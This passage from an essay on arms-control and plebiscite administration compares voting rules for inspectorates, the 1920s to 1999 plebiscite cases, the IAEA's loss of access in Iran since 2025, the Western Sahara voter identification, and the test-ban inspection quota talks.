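The Chemical Weapons Convention has a different rule for challenge inspections. A requested inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council, or 31 of its 41 members, vote within twelve hours to stop it. The council may stop it only if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

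| Rule | Example | If the members disagree | Who can stop an inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | Korean commission, two members named by each side | No inspection and no joint report | Either pair |
| Unanimity of three | Soviet test ban proposal of 1961, as the West understood it | No action | Any one of the three |
| Single head, jointly appointed | Western test ban plan | The Administrator applies the treaty's criteria | No single member, but any of the three powers can block the appointment |
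| Inspection unless stopped | Chemical Weapons Convention | The inspection goes ahead | 31 of 41 council members |

Disagreement protected the party under suspicion in Korea and under the Soviet proposal, but under the Chemical Weapons Convention it protects the party requesting the inspection. An inspection proceeds if eleven council members decline to vote against it, whereas a rule requiring majority approval would need 21 votes in favour. An accused state with many friends may easily collect the 21 abstentions that would block approval under a majority rule, but it will struggle to collect the 31 votes needed to stop an inspection under the Convention.

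No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection, so this rule has never had a real test. The voting threshold is unlikely to be the reason, since it favours the accuser. A government may not want to reveal the intelligence behind its suspicion, or may fear the embarrassment of finding nothing or a retaliatory request against its own plants. The right to request an inspection may not deter cheating much after almost thirty years without use, though some supporters of the convention might say that the threat alone is enough.

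The test ban negotiators got around the problem another way, by leaving fewer decisions to a vote. A party has less need to control each decision if it knows the most an inspectorate can do. In January 1959 the Soviet Union listed seven kinds of decision over which it wanted a veto. By November it had dropped or offered to drop nearly all of them, often because the negotiators had settled the matter in the treaty. For example, it gave up its veto over accusations of cheating when the West agreed that the organisation would not make any. It also offered to give up its veto over sending inspectors in return for a fixed annual quota of inspections.

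### Money, staff and dismissal

The budget stayed on the Soviet list longest. The Soviet Union argued that an organisation this expensive should need the consent of all three powers to spend money. The West replied that any one of them could then shut it down. A budget veto works more slowly than a veto over inspections, but it can have the same effect. In April 1961 the West accepted a veto over the total budget and over how to divide the cost. The Soviet Union still wanted a veto over each section of the budget, which would have let it fund an office in Vienna while blocking money for inspection teams.

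The two sides also negotiated over exchange rates. The Soviet Union had one rate of ten roubles to the dollar for tourists and another of four for most other purposes. The United States wanted the organisation to get the best rate available, so that no host could make inspections needlessly expensive. They compromised by omitting this requirement and having members pay their contributions in dollars, unless the Administrator approved another currency.

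The *Agreement concerning a military armistice in Korea* (1953), in "The World and Japan" Database, required the two sides to share the commission's costs equally. But each side also had to supply transport and communications, and inspectors who depend on their hosts for these can hardly arrive unannounced. The Poles and Czechoslovaks preferred to look after themselves and brought about 300 people each, while the 96 Swiss and 75 Swedes relied on the parties for support.

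Staff nationality caused some of the longest arguments in Geneva. The West said that Soviet technicians at a Soviet post would be torn between their employer and their country. The Soviet Union pointed to the mostly Western staff of existing international bodies and doubted that its own people would get useful jobs. By the end of 1959 the two sides had agreed that the staff of each post would be one third Soviet, one third British and American, and one third from other countries.

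They then disagreed over the last third of the jobs. The Soviet Union wanted to split these equally among Western allies, Soviet allies and uncommitted countries. In a post with 36 staff, that would have meant 16 people from each bloc and only four from uncommitted countries. The West wanted to leave the Administrator some discretion, but the Soviet Union feared that he would use it to hire Westerners, who would then hold two thirds of the jobs.

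A government can also put pressure on its own citizens after an international body has hired them. The annex on immunities that the three powers adopted in 1960 let each state deny its own nationals most of the protection that other staff would have. Those nationals kept immunity for their official acts, but it was not entirely clear that this immunity would last after they left the job.

The power to dismiss an administrator can matter as much as the power to appoint one. In April 2002, OPCW members removed the Director-General, José Bustani, by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, after a campaign by the United States, the organisation's largest contributor. An international labour tribunal ruled the next year that the dismissal was unlawful, but by then he had been replaced. The American offer of 1961 would have made it hard for one state to force a dismissal alone, though a bloc of four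 would have needed to win over only three others.

A safer rule might require votes from both sides to dismiss an administrator for a listed reason, such as a proven breach of confidentiality. That would protect an administrator who had reported something unwelcome, but it would also protect a biased one for as long as the side he favoured voted to keep him. Drafters have to decide whether they are more worried about losing an administrator over an unwelcome report or being unable to remove a biased one. The Soviet Union and the United States would have disagreed about this in 1961.

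### Could a biased inspector be more believable?

Most of these rules aim to make the administrator impartial. In *Which Side Are You On?*, Andrew Kydd (2003) argues that impartiality can make a mediator less believable. In his model, a mediator knows something about how willing one side is to fight and advises the other side on whether to make a concession.

In an example with invented figures, A can settle for a share worth 50 or demand one worth 70, and a war is worth 30 to A. If B is weak, it gives in to the demand nine times out of ten and fights otherwise, so the demand is worth 66 on average. If B is strong, it always fights.

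Only a mediator who is on A's side can persuade A to hold back. Such a mediator wants what A wants, so it will tell A to make the demand when B is weak and to settle when B is strong. A can therefore believe its advice to settle. A mediator who cares only about preventing war will advise settling in both cases, because any demand carries some risk of war. A learns nothing from this advice and will ignore it.

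Hörner and colleagues' mediator, by contrast, had to be unbiased. The difference is that their mediator can commit in advance to a rule for what it will propose, while Kydd's cannot, so listeners have to consider what Kydd's mediator stands to gain from each thing it says.

Part of Kydd's argument applies to inspectors. A finding is more convincing when it goes against the inspector's sympathies. If the Polish officers in Korea had reported illegal aircraft at Uiju, few people would have doubted them, and American officials might have believed a Swedish report that the North was complying. But the commission lost this advantage by insisting on joint reports, which let each pair suppress what the other had seen. The two commanders would have learned more from separate signed reports. Under the early Soviet plan for the test ban, foreign controllers at each post could similarly have recorded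 their dissent.

Kydd's suspicion of peacemakers also applies to inspectorates. An inspectorate that wants an agreement to survive may be tempted to overlook a small breach, even if it favors neither party. It must therefore be both neutral between the states and willing to report a breach that could end the agreement and its own job.

The argument for choosing a biased inspector is much weaker than the argument for choosing a biased mediator. A mediator can speak privately to one side, but an inspector has to convince the accuser, the accused and usually other governments. An inspector who leans towards the accuser is believable when he clears a suspect but much less so when he finds a breach, which is when his report matters most. An inspector can also bring back evidence that others can check. A second laboratory can test a sample and other people can read a flight record, whereas a mediator's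 claim that B would fight is hard to check. More evidence of this kind reduces the need to know an inspector's sympathies.

An arms control agreement can gain some of the benefit of bias without giving up neutrality. On the day it proposed the dismissal rule, the United States also proposed a new formula for inspection teams on the territory of the three nuclear powers. The other side would supply the leader and half the team, and uncommitted countries would supply the rest. The suspicious government could have believed its own inspectors if they found nothing, and the uncommitted members could have confirmed any breach to everyone else.

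## Securing control on the ground

The commission that tried to hold a plebiscite in Tacna-Arica in 1925 had a Chilean member, a Peruvian member and an American chairman. It decided by majority vote, so it could not split evenly the way the Korean commission later did. But Chile governed the territory, so even when the American and the Peruvian outvoted the Chilean, the commission depended on Chilean officials and police to carry out the decision.

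The League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, had no such difficulty in the Saar in 1935, because it already governed the territory. In East Timor in 1999, the UN ran the vote while Indonesia remained in charge of security. The three cases give some idea of what a neutral administrator can achieve without controlling the police, the officials and the roads.

### Tacna-Arica, 1925 to 1926

Chile took the provinces of Tacna and Arica from Peru in the War of the Pacific, which began in 1879. The peace treaty of 1883 let Chile hold them for ten years, after which the inhabitants would vote on which country to join. The two governments never agreed on the terms of the vote, and Chile stayed. In 1922 the two countries asked the President of the United States to arbitrate.

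Peru argued that Chile had made a fair vote impossible. Its complaints included the expulsion of priests and other citizens, a labour boycott and the misuse of conscription. Calvin Coolidge considered them in his award, printed as the United Nations' *Tacna-Arica question (Chile, Peru)* (1925), but ruled on 4 March 1925 that the vote should go ahead with Chile still governing the territory.

Peru then asked for American troops during the vote or, failing that, a police force recruited from the local population. According to Time, Coolidge replied that he had made the award personally, not on behalf of the US government, so he would not send American troops. A reply published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian shows that when Peru reported new expulsions, he told it to take them to the plebiscite commission once it was formed. He had made the commission responsible for stopping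 abuses but had given it no force to do so.

The first chairman was General John Pershing, who had commanded the American army in France during the First World War. After about three months in the territory, he persuaded the commission to adopt eleven prerequisites for a fair vote. The Office of the Historian's *Resolution Adopted by the Plebiscitary Commission on November 2, 1925* (1925) lists them all.

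Several of the prerequisites concerned soldiers and police. Chile had to cut its army in the territory to roughly the size of the force Peru kept in an equal area just to the north. It had to reduce the police, the secret service and the carabineers (a militarised police force) to their numbers on 20 July 1922, when the two countries signed the arbitration agreement. It could exceed these limits only if the commission did not object. Soldiers and policemen also had to give up civil posts, such as district inspector.

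Chile had to lift restrictions on entering, leaving and travelling within the territory that might hinder voters or campaigners, and to change its hotel and guest regulations where they interfered with the vote. It had to end censorship of the press, post, telephone and telegraph, and to protect both sides' meetings and flags equally. It also had to bring back, at its own expense, any man within its jurisdiction who could make a plausible case that he had a right to vote and had left against his will since April 1924.

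The commission could also demand the removal of any official it judged to be using his position to suppress opinion, but the Chilean authorities would choose his replacement. Pershing's original draft would have required Chile to replace all the police and carabineers with men who had never served in the territory. The adopted text let Chile keep the existing men, up to the permitted number, unless the commission objected to them individually.

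In *The Consul at Arica (Von Tresckow) to the Secretary of State*, Pershing reports that Agustín Edwards, the Chilean member, had already told him during a visit on the evening of 19 October that it made no difference how many officials the commission removed. Edwards said other Chileans would take their places, and all Chileans felt the same way about Peruvians. He said no Chilean policeman could be expected to intervene for Peruvians against his own people. He thought the plebiscite was impossible and suggested looking for another settlement.

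This is Pershing's account of a private conversation, and Edwards had a reason to make the problem sound like nobody's fault. When Pershing asked whether Chile would accept the blame if the vote was impossible, Edwards replied that there was no need to blame anyone. Pershing believed that Chile was working to prevent a vote. Whether or not Chile was obstructing the vote, a commission that depended on Chilean policemen could not protect Peruvian voters.

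A few days after that visit, Pershing cabled that he had asked Chile to withdraw officers in proportion to the conscripts it was discharging, to move the troops publicly and to tell the commission beforehand. Edwards replied with Chile's formal objection that these conditions infringed its sovereignty. Pershing told him that the plebiscite could not work unless Chile recognised the commission's authority.

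The treaty of 1883 had put the territory under Chilean law, and Coolidge's award had left it there. On this legal basis, the Chilean member entered a reservation in December, which Pershing sent to Washington in *The President of the Plebiscitary Commission (Pershing) to the Secretary of State*. Chile would cooperate in drawing up the rules for registration and voting, but it reserved its rights against any decision that touched its laws and jurisdiction. However good the commission's election rules were, Chile would therefore keep final authority over the police outside the polling stations.

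The commission continued for another six months. On 9 December it set the vote for 15 April 1926 and accused Chile of obstruction in the preamble to the motion, as Time's *LATIN AMERICA* reported, and in January it delayed all the dates by fifteen days. Pershing went home that month, and General William Lassiter replaced him. By March Lassiter was convinced that Chile had failed to meet the prerequisites and that a fair vote was impossible. Peru's member proposed postponing the vote indefinitely and blaming Chile. Chile's member proposed a resolution that Chile had done everything required.

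Lassiter could have settled the matter with his own vote, and he wanted to end the proceedings. But Frank Kellogg, the US Secretary of State, hoped to broker a deal between the two governments and did not want the commission to assign blame yet. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Chile (Collier)*, Kellogg wrote that he was advising Lassiter to take no action for the present and to adjourn again. Lassiter, the neutral chairman, took this advice from a government with its own plans, and Peru had to wait.

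The commission abandoned the plebiscite in June 1926, when it adopted the *Resolution of the Plebiscitary Commission Terminating the Plebiscitary Proceedings* (1926). Three years later Chile and Peru divided the territory by treaty, without a vote by the inhabitants. Chile kept Arica and returned Tacna to Peru, as Time's *Midnight Cure* reported.

American troops might not have been enough to make the vote fair. They could have guarded meetings and polling stations, but after more than forty years of Chilean rule many Peruvians had left, and others would have had to keep living among hostile neighbours after the troops left. Pershing's prerequisites could have removed some obstacles to a fair vote, but only if Chile had chosen to carry them out.

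### The Saar, 1935

The Treaty of Versailles gave France the Saar's coal mines and put the territory under the League for fifteen years, after which the inhabitants would choose between Germany, France and continued League rule. Until then, a five-member Governing Commission had all the powers of a government, including appointing and dismissing officials, so it could order measures that Pershing had to request.

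Even so, the commission could not rely on its own police. Most of them were local men, and by 1934 many sympathised with the German Front, a Nazi-led alliance campaigning for union with Germany. Geoffrey Knox, the commission's British chairman, could dismiss a disloyal policeman but had trouble finding a better one. Edwards had described much the same difficulty to Pershing, but Knox, unlike Pershing, was free to look for recruits abroad.

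In December 1934 the League sent an international force of about 3,300 soldiers under a British general. Britain supplied about 1,500 of them, Italy 1,300, Sweden 260 and the Netherlands 250. Neither France nor Germany took part. The soldiers stayed in reserve behind the local police in case of riots. A separate commission with Swiss, Swedish and Dutch members ran the vote, and foreign judges heard disputes about it.

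About 98 percent of registered voters took part in the Saar plebiscite on 13 January 1935. Union with Germany received 90.7 percent of the valid votes, continued League rule 8.9 percent and union with France 0.4 percent. The handover to Germany on 1 March was peaceful.

Much of this success probably depended on the consent of France and Germany. In June 1934 both governments had promised not to pressure voters or punish them afterwards. In December, before the soldiers arrived, they accepted the international force and agreed on what Germany would pay for the mines. Germany expected to win, so it had little reason to disrupt the vote. France had little hope of winning and did not want a fight over the result.

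The force had one soldier for roughly every 250 inhabitants, enough to deter a riot but hardly enough to delay the German army. Nobody knows what Hitler would have done if he had expected the Saar to choose the League. The case therefore shows that control of a territory works well when the stronger neighbour is content to let the vote happen, but it is much weaker evidence for cases where that neighbour wants to stop the vote.

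Control did not remove fear either. The German Front put heavy social pressure on its opponents, and voters knew that the League would leave if Germany won. A socialist in Saarbrücken could trust the ballot box and still worry about who would run the police in March. Germany had promised to protect the inhabitants for a year after the handover, but thousands of Hitler's opponents fled to France. Fear may have added to Germany's winning margin of more than 80 percentage points, but it seems unlikely to account for a margin that large in a mostly German-speaking region.

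### East Timor, 1999

Indonesia invaded East Timor, a Portuguese colony, in 1975 and later annexed it. In January 1999 the Indonesian president, B. J. Habibie, unexpectedly offered the East Timorese autonomy within Indonesia, or independence if they rejected it.

Indonesia, Portugal and the UN signed agreements on 5 May that made the UN responsible for organising the vote and Indonesia responsible for security. The UN mission had up to 280 unarmed police officers, who could only advise the Indonesian police, and 50 military liaison officers. The Indonesian army was supporting local militias that opposed independence and were already attacking people who favoured it. If an Indonesian officer helped a militia, the mission could complain to his superiors in Dili or Jakarta, but it could not remove him.

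The UN had one strong power on paper, since registration could not begin until the Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, confirmed that conditions were safe enough. He postponed registration twice because they were not, then let it start on 16 July although Indonesia had still not brought the militias under control. He had reasons to go ahead, as Habibie was politically weak, another president might have withdrawn the offer, and East Timorese leaders wanted the vote.

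On 30 August, 98.6 percent of about 450,000 registered voters took part, and 78.5 percent of the valid votes rejected autonomy. The UN announced the result on 4 September. The militias, with help from Indonesian soldiers, then began a campaign of killing and burning. They and the soldiers killed more than a thousand people over the whole year, including several local members of the UN mission. Most of the population fled or were driven out, about a quarter of a million of them to Indonesian West Timor, and most of the territory's buildings burned. The UN evacuated almost all its foreign staff.

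Under heavy international pressure, Habibie agreed on 12 September to admit foreign troops. The Security Council authorised a force three days later, and its first soldiers landed on 20 September under Australian command. Indonesia's assembly accepted the result in October. The UN then governed East Timor until it became independent in May 2002.

The vote in East Timor took place and its result stood, even though Indonesia, an interested party, controlled the police. So a neutral administrator can sometimes get a true answer without controlling the ground. The UN ran registration itself, whereas Pershing's commission had to ask Chile to bring missing voters home. The UN also brought all the ballots to Dili and mixed them before counting, so that no militia could find out how a particular village had voted. Most important, the voters were determined enough to queue despite the threats.

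The wide margin also made the result harder to dispute. If only 52 percent had rejected autonomy, nobody could have ruled out that intimidation had changed the outcome, and Indonesia would have had a stronger case for refusing to accept it. The UN mission could not have known the margin in advance. Because it did not control the police, it could not guarantee a fair result or protect voters from reprisals after a clear one.

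| | Tacna-Arica, 1925–26 | Saar, 1935 | East Timor, 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who governed | Chile | League of Nations | Indonesia |
| Who policed | Chile | Local police under the League, with 3,300 foreign soldiers in reserve | Indonesia, with unarmed UN advisers |
| Who could remove obstructive officials | Chile, at the commission's request | The League's Governing Commission | Indonesia |
| What happened | No vote; partition by treaty in 1929 | Vote, then a peaceful handover | Vote, then mass violence and foreign intervention |

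### Inspectors in Iran since June 2025

An inspectorate is nearly always in Pershing's position, because no state will let inspectors govern it. The IAEA needs Iran's permission to enter the country and its nuclear sites, though it has a legal right to that permission. A safeguards agreement in force since 1974 requires Iran to report its nuclear material and let inspectors check that none of it goes missing.

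The inspectors depend on what they call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the material is. They count and measure it, then use seals, cameras and repeat visits to confirm that it has not moved. If the record breaks, they have to count everything again, and even a complete recount may not show what happened to any missing material.

Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) says that the agency stopped inspecting when the attacks began and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. Iran's parliament voted on 25 June to suspend cooperation with the agency, and the president signed the law a week later. According to UN News (2025), Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, replied that the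 law did not change Iran's treaty obligations.

Iran has done most to prolong the first interruption of inspections, though it did not cause it. It stopped reporting on its nuclear material and the design of its facilities, and it refused access everywhere except the Bushehr nuclear power plant, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). In Cairo on 9 September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed on procedures for inspecting all declared sites, including the bombed ones. By November, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities. In a statement published by the IAEA (2025), Grossi told the agency's board that this was not enough to restore full inspections.

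The partial recovery did not last. On 20 November 2025 the board passed a resolution asking for details of Iran's uranium stocks, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day. Araghchi said the resolution had disrupted cooperation, but the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* cites an IAEA report that Iran had taken no steps to implement the agreement before the resolution. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, and inspections stopped a second time.

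The IAEA estimates that Iran held 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, when the first attacks began. Of this, 440.9 kg was enriched to as much as 60 percent, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of that before the war. Further enrichment could turn the 440.9 kg into material for roughly ten bombs. In June 2026 the IAEA could no longer give any information on the size, composition or location of the stockpile.

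Inspectors have also had no access since February 2021 to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges, so the agency does not know how many Iran has. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan shortly before the June 2025 attacks, but the war began before inspectors could visit it, and the agency still does not know exactly where it is.

Commercial satellite images provide limited information. In February 2026 they showed vehicles regularly coming and going at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored its uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent, but not what the vehicles were carrying. In October Grossi told the Security Council that the agency had seen no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the bombed facilities. He added that "nothing replaces access", according to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*.

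The latest IAEA report, dated 13 November 2026, describes much the same situation as the June report. The Iranian news site Tabnak published a Persian version as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). In September and October, inspectors checked the nuclear material at Bushehr and prepared to verify spent fuel before it moves to a new store. Iran refused them access everywhere else. The agency again could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared material in peaceful use, though this does not show that Iran has diverted any.

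Iran says normal inspections are impossible while the American president keeps threatening further attacks. A deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said in November that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*.

Iran has some grounds for this. Foreign governments have bombed sites that it had opened to inspectors, and a new inspection report could show them what survived. This is the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

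But the danger of attack does not explain which sites Iran keeps closed. The June 2025 attacks left 13 of its 22 declared facilities undamaged. Only three of those are at Bushehr, and the other ten include small research reactors whose locations are publicly known. Iran reported attacks on the Bushehr site on four occasions in March and April 2026, one of which damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor, yet it admitted inspectors there on 1 June. Iran may keep Bushehr open because it needs the plant to run smoothly and has little there to hide. It may also be withholding access elsewhere to use in negotiations.

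On 17 June 2026, Donald Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum under which a final deal would settle what happened to the enriched uranium, possibly by diluting it inside Iran under IAEA supervision. Three weeks later, Trump declared the memorandum over. The IAEA had been ready to supervise, but it could not keep either government in the deal.

On 9 September 2026 the agency's board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for breaching its safeguards obligations, the first such referral in twenty years. By mid-November the referral had not opened any more sites to inspectors, and Grossi was asking for less than full access. The November report urged Iran to take "incremental steps" that would let inspectors return, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

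Unlike a plebiscite administration, an arms inspectorate needs cooperation from the host's enemies as well as from the host, including a promise not to attack the places it inspects. Chile could have given Pershing everything he asked for, but Iran could not have kept inspectors safe at Natanz in June 2025, because other states were bombing it.

### The least an administrator needs

Pershing's prerequisites are a good starting point for a list of powers because he wrote them after watching a hostile government at work. The other cases add some things he lacked. An inspectorate cannot command a state's police, so for inspections some of these powers must be written into the agreement as automatic consequences.

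- **Entry.** The administrator decides which of its staff come in, and the host has to issue their visas in advance. In a plebiscite this covers returning voters and journalists too. In an inspection, the other parties also promise not to attack the sites.
- **Movement.** The staff have their own vehicles, unlike the inspection teams in Korea, and can travel without asking for permission each time.
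- **Communications.** The administrator can send reports and samples out without the host reading or delaying them. Voters and campaigners need uncensored post, telephones and newspapers as well.
- **Protection of witnesses.** Voters, local staff and anyone who gives evidence need protection from reprisals, and they need it for some time after the result. The year that Germany promised in the Saar was too short to reassure its opponents, and East Timor's voters had no force to protect them until three weeks after the vote.
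- **Removal of obstruction.** The administrator can dismiss an official who obstructs the work and can reject his replacement. Pershing's commission gained only a right to request dismissals. An inspectorate could instead have a rule that refusing access for a fixed number of days counts as a breach.
- **The right to declare the task impossible.** The administrator can stop without approval from any government, including its own. The agreement sets a date by which it must decide, so that it cannot put off the decision as Lassiter did. Using this right can be costly, since a refusal by Annan in July 1999 might have spared East Timor the violence of September but lost it the chance of independence. The agreement also has to say what happens next. When Lassiter's commission gave up, nothing in the award made Chile leave, and it governed the whole territory for another three years.

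## Fixing what is counted and what counts as proof

An administrator can have all of these powers and still fail because the parties disagree about what it should count or what would prove a breach. In Western Sahara, the UN spent most of the 1990s working out who could vote in a referendum that never took place. In the test ban talks, the United States and the Soviet Union both accepted on-site inspections in principle but could not agree whether to hold three a year or seven.

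### The voters of Western Sahara

Spain left Western Sahara in 1976. Morocco claims it, and the Polisario Front, a movement backed by Algeria, wants it to be independent. In 1988 both accepted a plan for a referendum in which the territory's people would choose between independence and integration with Morocco. The Security Council created a mission, MINURSO, to run the referendum, and the plan gave the UN's Special Representative sole responsibility for everything related to the vote. A ceasefire began in September 1991, and the vote was due in January 1992.

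The voter roll for the Western Sahara referendum was supposed to start from a Spanish census of 1974, which had counted about 74,000 people. Polisario wanted to stay close to the census. Morocco wanted to add people of Saharan origin whose families had moved north, many of whom lived in Morocco. In December 1991 the UN Secretary-General widened the criteria to include, for example, people whose father was born in the territory and people who had lived there for six years in a row before December 1974. Both sides could guess how the added voters would vote, so the choice of criteria would largely determine the result.

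Applicants also had to prove that they met the criteria. Many came from nomadic families without papers, so the UN's Identification Commission relied heavily on the spoken testimony of tribal elders from both sides. Either side could delay the work by keeping its elders away.

The UN had also let the parties hand out and submit the application forms everywhere except Mauritania. *Keeping it Secret*, a Human Rights Watch report from 1995, points out that this gave Morocco a chance to leave out Sahrawis who might vote for independence. A member of the commission said there was "no way of knowing who may have been excluded".

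Interviews began in August 1994, stopped in May 1996 and resumed in December 1997. By late 1998 the commission had interviewed everyone except applicants from three disputed tribal groupings, most of whom lived in Morocco. Polisario had resisted admitting these groups as a whole. But it wanted the commission to interview 603 of their members who were in the 1974 census and lived in Mauritania or near Tindouf, the Algerian town where Polisario has its refugee camps. Morocco refused to take part in those interviews, according to the United Nations (1999). Each side's view of who counted as Saharan seems to have depended partly on where the applicants lived.

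MINURSO's *History* gives the results of the interviews, and the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the situation concerning Western Sahara* (2000) gives the final count of appeals.

| Applicants | Interviewed | Found eligible | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisputed groups | 147,249 | 84,251 | About 79,000 |
| Three disputed groups | 51,220 | 2,130 | 54,889 |

The commission accepted 57 percent of the first set of applicants and 4 percent of the second. Moroccan officials questioned its impartiality and warned that there would be no referendum if anyone from the Sahara was denied a vote. Nearly all the appeals from the disputed groups (53,327) were against exclusion. The commission had turned down fewer people than that at interview, so some appeals presumably came from applicants who had never attended one. If half had succeeded, the roll would have grown by about 31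 percent.

The commission had taken more than five years, including the break, to interview about 198,000 people, and it now faced more than 130,000 appeals. In 1920, the Schleswig commission had taken seven days to rule on objections. Morocco insisted that every rejected applicant could bring new witnesses, while Polisario wanted strict limits on which appeals the commission would hear.

In February 2000 the Secretary-General reported that the timetable was no longer valid, as the United Nations' *Security Council Extends MINURSO Mandate until 31 May* (2000) records. Every technical solution had led to a new difficulty, and the plan had no way to enforce the result if one side rejected it. In May his envoy, James Baker, thought the referendum was "as distant as ever". The United Nations' *Security Council Extends MINURSO Mandate until 28 February 2001* (2000) reports that Morocco later that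 year proposed direct talks on a political solution instead, subject to its sovereignty. The UN shelved the referendum without hearing the appeals.

A better rule for deciding who was eligible might still not have led to a vote. In 2003 Baker proposed a new referendum in which Moroccan settlers who had lived in the territory since 1999 could vote, which should have suited Morocco. Polisario accepted the plan, but Morocco would not agree to any vote in which independence was an option. It is hard to tell whether Morocco already held this view in the 1990s. If it did, the dispute over tribes and witnesses let it avoid saying so for years.

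### The end of the mission

In 2007 Morocco offered Western Sahara autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty. On 31 October 2025 the Security Council adopted resolution 2797, which extended MINURSO for a year and referred to the Moroccan proposal as a basis for negotiations. According to the United Nations (2025), eleven members voted in favour, China, Pakistan and Russia abstained, and Algeria did not take part.

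A year later the Council could not agree on another extension. An American draft would have made autonomy the only basis for talks and removed the word "referendum" from the mission's name. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Sahara occidental* (2026) reports that this draft received eleven votes on 30 October 2026, but Russia vetoed it. A Russian draft to extend the mission unchanged for another year got only three votes.

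The mandate expired at midnight on 31 October. Secretary-General António Guterres said this did not end the people's right to self-determination, according to allAfrica's *Western Sahara*. *UN peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara ends after 35 years* (2026) reports that Morocco's foreign minister called the reference to a referendum in the mission's name an "anachronism". Military observers began leaving on 16 November, and the UN expects to close the headquarters by the end of January 2027, according to Agence Afrique.

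The voter list has little practical value now. *Counting for Nothing* (2021), a history of the Identification Commission, concludes that any new settlement would require a fresh survey. People counted in the 1974 census are now at least 52, and many of those the commission interviewed have presumably died.

### Three inspections or seven

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does. In the summer of 1958, experts from both blocs met in Geneva to work out whether instruments could tell the two apart. They concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). If the instruments could not identify a tremor, someone would have to inspect the site.

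This shared technical basis lasted only a few months. In January 1959 the United States announced that new data from its underground tests showed that explosions were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than previously thought. Its Air Force analysts had also greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists rightly challenged the figures, but the American work was so secret that the error took years to find.

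Physicists then raised the possibility of muffling a test by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. In July 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser told him that a 100-kiloton explosion might be made to look like one of half a kiloton. Soviet territory was thought to have about 1,715 tremors of at least that size a year, and unless the United States inspected all of them, it would have almost no chance of catching a series of small tests. The worry was theoretical, since muffling even a ten-kiloton test would have meant digging out about a million cubic metres of rock.

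Negotiators could therefore use seismology to make a rough count of unexplained tremors above a certain size, but not to decide what share of them to inspect. In 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests only above a magnitude of 4.75, equivalent to about 20 kilotons, and to inspect a fifth of the unidentified tremors above that level, which meant about 20 inspections a year. The inspections were meant to deter cheating, and there was no seismological reason why a fifth was the right share for that purpose.

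| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1959 | 100 a year, in internal discussions | A fixed quota, with "no large number" needed |
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| 1961 | 12 to 20 | None, from November |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Late February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | Inspections still preferred, no number pressed | None |

Replacing a Soviet veto with a quota of inspections made the treaty depend on one number, and a misunderstanding then made that number harder to settle. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy in December 1962 that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four inspections would be enough. Dean denied it, and his interpreter supported him. Khrushchev may have believed he had already met the American demand, then heard it was eight to ten. In March 1963 he told the British ambassador that he "would add not a single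 one".

By then the two sides were closer than they appeared, because Kennedy had authorised his chief negotiator to accept five inspections. But both leaders had reasons to resist that had little to do with earthquakes. Khrushchev thought inspectors would be spies, and he later wrote that they would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. He was partly right about the spying, since Eisenhower had wanted inspections partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into the country. Kennedy needed the Senate to ratify the treaty, and opposition from the Joint Chiefs of Staff could have defeated it there.

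Compromising on five inspections might not have produced a treaty either. The negotiators had also failed to agree on how an inspection would work, and an inspection is much less useful if the host country can choose the site.

### Arguments about "adequate" verification

Political scientist Nancy Gallagher examines the test ban debates in *The Politics of Verification* (1999). Nearly everybody in such debates supports "adequate" or "effective" verification, but they mean different things by it. People who expect the other side to cheat whenever it can will demand near-certain detection, while those who think it mostly wants the agreement will accept a reasonable chance of detection. Their disagreement is about the rival and the value of arms control, so better instruments alone will not settle it.

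In the American debate of 1963 over a nuclear test ban, Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, and the Joint Chiefs could accept the same seismic data and still disagree about the treaty. McNamara thought that having no treaty was riskier than undetected cheating. The Joint Chiefs believed that American security depended on continued testing, so they thought a treaty was not worth even a small chance of Soviet cheating.

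New data did not bring the two governments to agreement either. By 1962 an American research programme called Vela had found that the Soviet Union had fewer small tremors that could be confused with nuclear tests than American experts had thought. The Soviet government concluded that inspections were unnecessary, while the American government concluded that it still needed them. Decades later, instruments could detect most tests above one kiloton, but American opponents of the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests still argued that nobody could verify it.

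Technical findings still had some influence. The United States reduced its request from 20 inspections to seven as seismology improved, though the wish for a treaty after the Cuban missile crisis probably helped too. Gallagher's argument does not show that demands for more inspections are insincere. A government may have good reasons to distrust its rival, in which case its demands are both political and sensible.

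### Two hundred sites

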